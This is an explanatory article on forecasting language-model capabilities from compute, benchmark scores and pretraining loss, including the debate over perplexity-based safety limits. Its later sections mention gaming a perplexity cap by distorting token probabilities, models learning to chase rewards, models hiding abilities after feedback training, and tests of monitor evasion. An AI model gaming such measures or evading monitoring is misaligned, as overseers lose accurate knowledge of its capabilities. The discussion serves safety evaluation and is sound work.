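Suppose three base models score 40, 50 and 60 points after pretraining with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. Each tenfold increase adds 10 points, so a base model pretrained with 10²⁶ operations would score 80. If tuning adds 7 points at any size, that model would score 87 after tuning.

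The developer of the largest model has released only a tuned version, which scores 67, so the forecaster fits a line to 40, 50 and 67. The best-fitting line passes through the average of the data, 52.3 points at 10²³ operations, and its slope is (67 − 40) / 2, or 13.5 points per tenfold increase. The forecast for 10²⁶ operations, three tenfold increases above the average, is 52.3 + 3 × 13.5, or about 93. That is 13 points too high for an untuned model and 6 too high for a tuned one.

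| Which models are tuned | Scores in the fit | Points per tenfold increase | Forecast at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40, 50, 60 | 10 | 80 |
| All three | 47, 57, 67 | 10 | 87 |
| Only the largest | 40, 50, 67 | 13.5 | 93 |
| Only the smallest | 47, 50, 60 | 6.5 | 72 |

A 7-point gain in the largest model's score raises the forecast by 13 points, because it steepens the line that the forecast extends. The same gain in the smallest model's score lowers the forecast by 8 points. The largest models in a collection are often the newest, and newer models have usually had more tuning or more practice with the test format. In such collections, forecasts that ignore tuning are likely to be too high.

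Scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, so the 7 points from tuning equal the gain from using about five times (10^0.7) the compute. The mistake also affects estimates of the compute needed to reach a given score. According to the fitted line, a developer needs about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a score of 80, but the true figure is 2 × 10²⁵ with tuning and 10²⁶ without it.

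### Four errors

In the example, tuning adds the same number of points at every scale. A forecaster can correct for this by fitting base and tuned models separately, or by adding a term for tuned models to the equation, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did for newer models. Both corrections require knowing how much tuning each model has had, and a model labeled "base" may now have had some.

Tuning can also change the slope. If it added 3, 5 and 7 points to the three models instead of 7 to each, the tuned scores would be 43, 55 and 67, rising by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. A tuned model trained with 10²⁶ operations would then score 91. A forecaster who added the largest existing model's 7-point gain to the base forecast would predict 87. The gain depended on size in the FLAN experiments, where tuning lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones.

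Forecasts can also misjudge the compute at which scores rise above chance. If every untuned model in the collection scores 25% on a four-option test, the fitted line is flat and predicts 25% at any compute. Snell and colleagues point out that forecasts can be highly accurate once existing models have risen above chance, but that forecasting from chance-level scores remains unsolved. When models were tuned on similar questions, their MMLU scores started to rise at 1/23 of the compute, so a forecast based on untuned models could greatly overestimate the compute that tuned models need to beat chance.

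The last error is hard to avoid even with good data, because tuning methods keep improving after the forecast. If better methods add 15 points by the time the developer trains the model with 10²⁶ operations, it scores 95 instead of 87. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Researchers can track such improvements by fixing the base models and the tuning budget and seeing how scores rise over the years. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a test that does this for AI agents, which get ten hours on a single processor to tune one small base model as well as they can. The overall score combines results from four base models and seven benchmarks.

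A better-tuned model can outperform one trained with more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An online post, *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, related compute to the length of the tasks models can complete. Its author no longer considers the data relevant. Task lengths have grown faster since reasoning models arrived, and there are no accurate compute figures for recent closed models.

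### Compute-equivalent gain

The factor of five in the example is a compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it for any improvement that developers make after pretraining, including tuning, prompts and tools. They measure the score of a model trained with compute *C* when it has the improvement, then estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the improvement would need for the same score. The gain is *C*′ / *C*.

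Davidson and colleagues used scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and most of their estimates are lower bounds. If a small improved model outscores a larger plain one, the gain is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. The estimates are now dated, since they concern models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) expresses the improvement from the first generation of reasoning models as a multiple of training compute. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models and found the amount of compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. It then divided that amount by the training compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on.

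| Improvement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | More than 26 | 2023 |
| InstructGPT's tuning | Human ratings of replies | More than 3,900 | 2023 |
| InstructGPT's tuning | TruthfulQA and two summarization tests | More than 130 | 2023 |
| InstructGPT's tuning | Many other benchmarks | None | 2023 |
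| Tuning on a stronger model's explanations | A range of benchmarks | About 10 | 2023 |
| Reasoning training, GPT-4o to o1 | GPQA, graduate-level science | About 9 | 2025 |
| Reasoning training, Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | Science and mathematics | Between 1 and 100, centered on 10 | 2025 |

Estimates of the compute-equivalent gain from InstructGPT's tuning range from no gain to a factor of 3,900, so each estimate describes improvement on a particular test. The highest comes from multiplying the separate gains from demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues consider it overly optimistic because the training optimized for human approval.

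A very large gain may also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on the test. A seven-point improvement equals a fivefold increase in compute if each tenfold increase adds 10 points, but a ten-millionfold increase if each tenfold increase adds only one. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google tuned on scientific papers. Using a straight-line fit, they estimated a gain of 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on the harder MATH benchmark. Choosing the model's most common answer from many attempts raised the MATH figure to 1.2 million. They call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the true relationship isn't a straight line.

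Epoch's figures combine the effects of training and longer replies, since reasoning models also write much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Epoch attributes roughly half of the Claude gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to the longer thinking. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken.

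The gain can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies pretraining methods, therefore treats it as a function of compute instead of a single number. It warns that if a method helps large models more, its measured gain will seem to grow over time just because models are getting larger. A forecaster could easily mistake this change in slope for steady improvement in methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both the fall in compute needed for a given ability and the rise in ability at a given compute, but it has too few models at different scales to show how either depends on size.

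The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training. The figure depends on how the author combines different levels of ability. An earlier study of pretraining up to 2023 found a factor of about 3. In the invented example, a factor of 3 would add 5 points a year at fixed compute, a factor of 16 would add 12 and a factor of 60 would add 18.

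A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers 3× per year too low but the post's new range too high, because developers may have prepared later models more specifically for the benchmarks and more test questions may have leaked into the training data. The author agreed that these were important limitations and gave a range of 2× to 200× for the following year, with 80% confidence. This range is so wide that knowing only how much compute a given score takes now does little to predict how much it will take a year later.

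### Placing model families on a common scale

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) allow for differences between model families by measuring ability directly. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so a few weighted averages can summarize all eight scores. Three averages accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and one of them, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

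Within a family, these measures rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but each family had its own line:

*S* = θ_f log₁₀ *C* + ν_f.

Here *S* is the model's position in the shared space of abilities, θ_f is how fast family *f* gains ability with compute, and ν_f sets the family's starting level. The score on a new test is then

score = σ(β · *S* + α),

where α and β are the same for every family. A family with better training data has a different line for *S*, while the link between ability and the new test stays the same.

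Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. By their measure of general ability alone, a Falcon model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches a Llama 2 model trained with about 4 × 10²³. A Qwen1.5 model trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁴. A fit to raw compute would predict the same score for the Falcon and Qwen models.

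To test the method, the researchers fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On a word-unscrambling task, the typical error was 11 points when they predicted from compute and 6 when they used the ability measures. On two-digit multiplication, where they fitted the method only to even smaller models, the errors were 35 and 10 points. Both tasks were on the list of emergent abilities. The researchers also published predictions in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

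The same approach can show a change in slope. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for GSM8K with ordinary solved examples and with examples that include written-out reasoning. The next table gives the scores on these curves and the compute-equivalent gains they imply.

| Llama 2-equivalent compute | Ordinary examples | Examples with reasoning | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.5 |
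| 10²³ | 7.0% | 19.0% | 11 |
| 10²⁴ | 18.2% | 64.3% | 83 |

The last gain depends on extrapolating the curve for ordinary examples far beyond the models tested. Still, a forecaster who measured the benefit of written reasoning at 10²² operations would have dismissed it. The models here reasoned because of the prompt, but developers now tune models to reason by default, and that tuning may also help large models more than small ones.

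The method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, so a forecast for a model that does not exist yet still relies on its family's compute trend, which a new tuning method can shift. The method also assumes that the eight benchmarks measure ability fairly. If a developer adds multiple-choice questions to pretraining, the model's MMLU score rises, and the method predicts higher scores on unrelated tests. Ruan and colleagues left tuned models out of the main analysis to avoid such complications. They fitted tuned models separately, with similar results, and could predict GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from much weaker tuned models.

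### The best tuned models at each level of compute

A developer with a fixed budget may care less about average scores than about the scores good tuning can achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate these achievable scores in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They gathered results for about 5,000 models, mainly from a public leaderboard for open models, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each tuned model, they recorded the score and the pretraining compute of its base model. They then fitted a curve that about 98% of tuned models should score below for any given amount of pretraining compute.

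The curve has the form

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* σ(*a* + *bz*),

where *z* is log₁₀ of the compute, *y*₀ is the lowest level, *L* is the height of the rise and *b* cannot be negative. An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the data. To place the curve near the top, Zhang and colleagues used a lopsided penalty. If a model scores *r* points above the curve, the penalty is 0.98*r*, and if it scores *r* points below, the penalty is 0.02*r*. One model 10 points above therefore counts as much as 49 models 10 points below, and the curve settles where about 2% of models lie above it.

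Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because the highest score tends to rise as people submit more models, even if nobody's methods improve. It can also depend on a single outlier. A tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%. They do not try to explain the result, but note that other developers usually reproduce a real advance.

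The table gives the curve's values at 10²⁴ operations and compares the six tests.

| Test | 98th percentile at 10²⁴ | Gain from tuning | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 82.8% | Large | Some early rise |
| MATH, hardest problems | 53.9% | Large | Rising |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
| MuSR, multi-step reasoning | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
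| GPQA | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

The developers' own base models scored close to the curve for tuned models on MMLU-Pro, but far below it in mathematics. A base model's score is therefore a reasonable guide to the score tuning can achieve on a test of knowledge, but a poor guide in mathematics. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of typical tuning because it compares a few official base models with the top scorers in a large group of tuned ones.

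To check stability, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On the four stable tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This check does little to detect a curve that is too high, because even a curve above every model would miss the target by only 2 points. They therefore also measured the lopsided penalty, which rises when the curve is too high, and it stayed stable on the same four tests. Except in mathematics, the leaderboard curves also remained above nearly all the best scores of models released up to March 2026.

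These checks compare older and newer models over the same range of compute, because the researchers avoided extrapolation. They show that a limit at a given compute can hold for a year or more, but they do not test a forecast like the one in the example, which extended a line to a hundred times the compute of the largest model.

In mathematics, the highest score reachable with a given amount of compute kept rising. More than the intended 2% of newer models exceeded the old curve, mostly at the high end of compute. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the scores a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the beginning and end of the period their data covers. Their estimate rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Pretraining accounts for some of this increase, since newer models of that size have trained on far more text. But the larger gain on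 MATH suggests that tuning and better data have helped most in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. For leading closed models, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between compute and scores on two mathematics tests, although GPQA scores clearly rose with compute.

### What an upper percentile can hide

The 98th percentile score depends on who submits models. Suppose 1,000 models share the same pretraining compute. Thirty come from skilled teams and score 70%, and 970 come from hobbyists and score 50%. The skilled teams' models are 3% of the total, so the 98th percentile is 70%. If the number of hobbyist models doubles, that share falls to 1.5% and the 98th percentile drops to 50%, although anyone could still tune a model to 70%. A few popular base models also dominate the leaderboard data. In the final period, 197 of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B and 185 were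 versions of Qwen2.5 14B.

A new method that only one team uses may have no effect on the curve until others adopt it. If many teams train on leaked questions, the curve rises without any gain in ability. Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage in a 2025 mathematics competition by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on an older test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 90 models, the researchers could not rule out a modest effect.

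The horizontal axis excludes tuning compute, so when developers use ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning, their models' scores rise but their horizontal positions stay the same. The shift in the mathematics limit may therefore partly reflect more computation as well as better methods. Each test also has its own curve, and models near the top of one may not be near the top of another. A single model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations is therefore unlikely to reach all six values in the table.

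The level that the top 2% of models reach is a sensible target for a company planning a product. It is less suitable for safety, because a single exceptional model could cause harm and a well-funded team may tune more effectively than anyone who submits to a public leaderboard.

### Which version of a model to test

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, before release. If they test a base model or an early checkpoint, a low score may be a poor guide to what the model will do after tuning. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI models, compared GPT-4 before and after tuning on 195 agent tasks, which included repairing servers and finding information online. The base version completed 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced a gain of about the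 same size.

The exact figure is uncertain because METR's staff spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and chose tasks of a difficulty that would show differences between these agents. With better tools and a second model to choose among possible actions, the tuned model's score rose from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant increase. METR's staff concluded that evaluators should tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. They also thought that large further gains might be hard to obtain, but called the evidence for this inconclusive. Developers later achieved such gains through reasoning training.

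Some people argue that developers should test base models too, because training on human feedback can stop a model from showing an ability it still has. If trainers rewarded a chess program for close games but punished it for winning, it would lose to them even though it could still win. Base models may also show some abilities best when tested in the format of their pretraining text, such as chess moves in standard notation.

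Others reply that developers want their models to be good at programming and long tasks, so tuning improves these abilities instead of hiding them. Base models do badly at such tasks even with careful prompts. In areas where tuned models refuse to help, such as biological weapons, critics of base-model testing propose testing a "helpful-only" version, which developers tune to perform as well as possible but don't train to refuse. One objection is that such a model is dangerous if someone steals it.

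METR's results support testing a helpful-only model on agent tasks. The case for testing base models is stronger for factual knowledge, since tuning barely raises MMLU-Pro scores and can lower factual recall. For such knowledge, testing a base model with good examples in its prompt is an easy additional check. But on any task that takes many steps, a low score from a base model is weak evidence of safety.

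At least one leading developer, Anthropic, now tests helpful-only versions of its models. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which did not show whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version took part but fell well short of being able to run such a campaign on its own. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version in the same kind of test for Mythos 5.1.

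Evaluators also check whether their tools limit a model's performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its own agent software with the specialized products of Anthropic and OpenAI, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Neither product enabled the models to complete longer tasks than METR's software did. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities combines 59 benchmarks and uses a model's highest score on each when there are several from different settings, such as levels of thinking effort. The highest score is closer to what the model can do, though using it may favor models that people have tested in more ways.

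None of these precautions covers future tuning methods, so Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measured danger as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and a warning threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. The right size for the buffer depends on how much tuning will improve before the next test. Past data give some guidance for MMLU-Pro, where the limit has been stable, but much less for fast-improving skills such as mathematics.

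## Forecasting from pretraining loss

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by tracking pretraining loss instead of benchmark scores. Developers measure it on the base model, before any separate tuning stage. It needs no prompt, answer format or scoring program, because the text shows which token was right at each position. It also tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, even when scores on some tasks jump.

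Researchers usually describe the relationship between loss and compute as

*L* = *E* + *A C*^(−α),

where *C* is the pretraining compute, *A* and α are fitted constants, and *E* is the floor, the error that remains because nobody could predict the text perfectly. Suppose the floor is 0.50, a model has a loss of 0.90, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the gap between the two. The loss then falls to 0.82 and next to 0.756. Each step is smaller than the last, but the steps follow a simple rule that a forecaster can extend.

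### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model predicts each of the last three words from the words before it and gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 1.54, is the loss. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Its exponential, here about 4.6, is the perplexity. Choosing with equal probability among 4.6 tokens at every step would give the same perplexity, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

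Two models' losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. For example, a model may have a lower loss on code than on a novel because code is full of predictable brackets and repeated names.

The models must also split the text into the same tokens. A second model might break "chocolate" into two tokens and give the first a probability of 0.1 and the second almost 1. Both models give the three words a combined probability of 0.01, for a total error of 4.61. But the second model's total is divided by four tokens instead of three, so its loss is 1.15 and its perplexity 3.2. Both are much lower than the first model's, even though the two models predict the sentence equally well.

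Evaluators can correct for this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which a computer stores it:

bits per byte = total error / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

With their spaces, the three words take up 22 bytes, so both models score 0.30 bits per byte.

### Loss and scores after tuning

Perplexity fell out of favor for comparing public models because it seemed to have little to do with how well they performed tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who tuned every model on each benchmark before ranking them, tested whether this was because the models had been unequally prepared for the tasks. They collected Wikipedia articles, StackExchange posts and scientific preprints from 2025, after all the models had been released, so none could have seen these texts in pretraining. They measured each model's bits per byte on each collection and compared the resulting rankings with those from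 the 24 benchmarks. They left out the Gemma models because the researchers' program gave unreliable perplexities for them.

Without tuning, perplexity rankings and benchmark rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.48, which means they ordered about 26% of model pairs differently. After equal tuning, the average was 0.74, or about 13% of pairs. In this second comparison, the researchers also tuned the models on part of each text collection before measuring perplexity. When they averaged perplexity over the three collections and scores over all the benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 without tuning to 0.84 with it.

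Forecasting requires a slightly different result, because the aim is to predict a model's score after tuning from its loss before tuning. For base models, the agreement between perplexity before this tuning and benchmark rankings after it was 0.78. The table shows the agreement between perplexity on the Wikipedia articles and six of the benchmarks.

| Test | Neither after tuning | Both after tuning | Base models only: perplexity before, score after |
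|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Winogrande | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| HellaSwag | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Word in Context | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

PIQA, Winogrande and HellaSwag resemble ordinary text prediction, and perplexity predicted scores on them fairly well even without tuning. QNLI and Word in Context require a model to judge a pair of sentences and answer in a fixed format. Most of perplexity's apparent failure to predict scores on those two tests disappeared once every model had been tuned. Perplexity still predicted GSM8K scores less well, perhaps because mathematics depends more on training that perplexity on general text doesn't measure.

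For models that developers had already instruction-tuned, perplexity before the extra tuning agreed with scores after it at only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues expected this, since instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. The perplexity of a released chat model is therefore a poor substitute for that of its base model, which many companies don't release.

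The rankings agree, but they don't predict what score a model will get. As with the agreement between benchmarks, much of this agreement probably reflects the difference between large and small models. Every model also received the same light, supervised tuning. The study shows that loss is a good guide to which of two base models will do better after the same tuning, but it doesn't measure how much either would gain from long reinforcement learning.

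### OpenAI's figures and the acceleration of 2026

Companies rarely publish the losses of their leading models. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on internal code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki links particular values to abilities that appeared at about the same time.

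| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that solved open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities, which Pachocki expects but can't name |

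GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, only 10 percentage points below the 47% assigned by the model that solved open problems.

Pachocki argues that loss stays informative for longer than benchmarks do. Most modern tests would have revealed little about GPT-2, and GPT-4 had nearly reached the top scores on tests from GPT-2's time. Loss also has an advantage over training compute because it falls when developers find better data or methods, not only when they use more chips.

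Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the data for METR. They fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, where the lines meet, and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

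The right rate to extend depends on what caused the break. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. A forum commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If so, part of the fall is catching up and won't continue at the same pace. If AI is increasingly speeding up the research, the pace could hold or increase. A few months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

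The measurement could also explain part of the break. OpenAI's recent models have trained on more code than its early ones, and the test text is code. Training on more code can lower the loss on code without improving the model as much on other text, so it affects loss the way training on the test task affects benchmark scores. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. The blogger thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the code into fewer tokens, the loss per token would be higher for the same quality of prediction, and the chart would understate progress between those two models.

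Microsoft has shown that companies can compare losses if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to the GPT-5.6 Sol base model's. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two figures are directly comparable. It suggests that other companies use bits per byte and a new shared test set.

### A limit set by perplexity

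Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

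In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company and published its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it.

His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's Chinese news report, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

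| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

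OpenAI's own chart supports this objection. As thezvi points out, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Anyone who had tracked only loss in that period would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and notes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure. A ceiling on capability gives them a reason to make a model look weak, the opposite of their incentive on a benchmark. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable despite having infinite perplexity. A subtler manipulation would be harder to notice. If a model gave a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to one token in every thousand and predicted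 the rest as before, its loss would rise by about 0.07, for example from 0.70 to 0.77. An auditor could look for oddities like this, but honest choices also affect the measure, including the training set-up and the format of the evaluation, which are mentioned in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

According to the same summary, Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even the slopes may mislead, because they depend on how much of the text is easy to predict. If every model predicts half the tokens in a text perfectly, those tokens add nothing to the total loss but still count in the average, so the average loss falls half as fast as it would on the other tokens alone.

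Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who can't lower their loss any further will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can directly teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from the same exchange that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, so capabilities might rise quickly once the limit was lifted. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including benchmarks taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research.

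### How much progress loss leaves out

The pairs of models in Kaplan's comparison show that the omission can be large, but they are selected examples. Ivanov estimated its average size from 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for tokenization, and fitted

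index = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date,

where the index is Epoch's and the release date is that of the tuned model. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. The coefficient *c* shows how much the index rises each year among models whose base versions predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0.

Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The rise at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% of the total improvement, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models.

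The estimate describes a period when developers were free to improve both pretraining and tuning. Under a cap, they would move people and computing power to post-training, which might raise the 6.9 points. Gains from tuning might also run out if the base models stopped improving, since reinforcement learning works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally. The data don't cover either situation. The sample is also small, with only nineteen models, several from the same developer. Estimates from a single developer's models varied more, though 52% stayed within their margins of error.

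Ivanov partly addresses the concern about code. Perplexities on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data, correlated strongly, and the choice among them hardly affected the result. OpenAI's use of code may therefore not matter much, though the training text of open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 probably differs less than that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2.

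### From a loss to a predicted score

Under Ivanov's equation, a forecast from pretraining loss must also account for improvements in post-training. Suppose a model released today has a loss of 0.80 and an index score of 150, and each fall of 0.01 in loss adds one point. A forecaster who expects the developer's base model to reach a loss of 0.68 in two years would add 12 points, for a forecast of 162. Better post-training, at 6.9 points a year, adds nearly 14 more and brings the forecast to 176. The uncertainty in that rate alone gives a range of 172 to 180.

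The first input is the future loss, which depends on planned compute, improvements in pretraining and the floor. Pachocki says that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's test text. Near the floor, loss will fall more slowly, and he expects small reductions to bring larger gains in ability. The example's rate of one point per 0.01 of loss would then be too low.

The forecaster also needs scores from tuned models whose base losses are known, to estimate how loss and score are related. These pairs are easy to get for open models but scarce for closed ones. The models must have had similar post-training, or the fitted line will mix the effects of pretraining and tuning, as it does in forecasts from compute. If the test measures agents, the forecaster must also predict what tools they will have and how long they will be able to reason.

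Even an accurate index forecast doesn't determine which specific tasks a model will be able to do. For tasks with enough training examples, Snell and colleagues address this by tuning small models to estimate the loss at which larger ones begin to succeed. Their method is harder to apply to tasks such as finding a new proof or a new way to break into a computer system. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI learned that a log-perplexity of 0.76 was enough for original mathematics by giving open problems to a model at that level.
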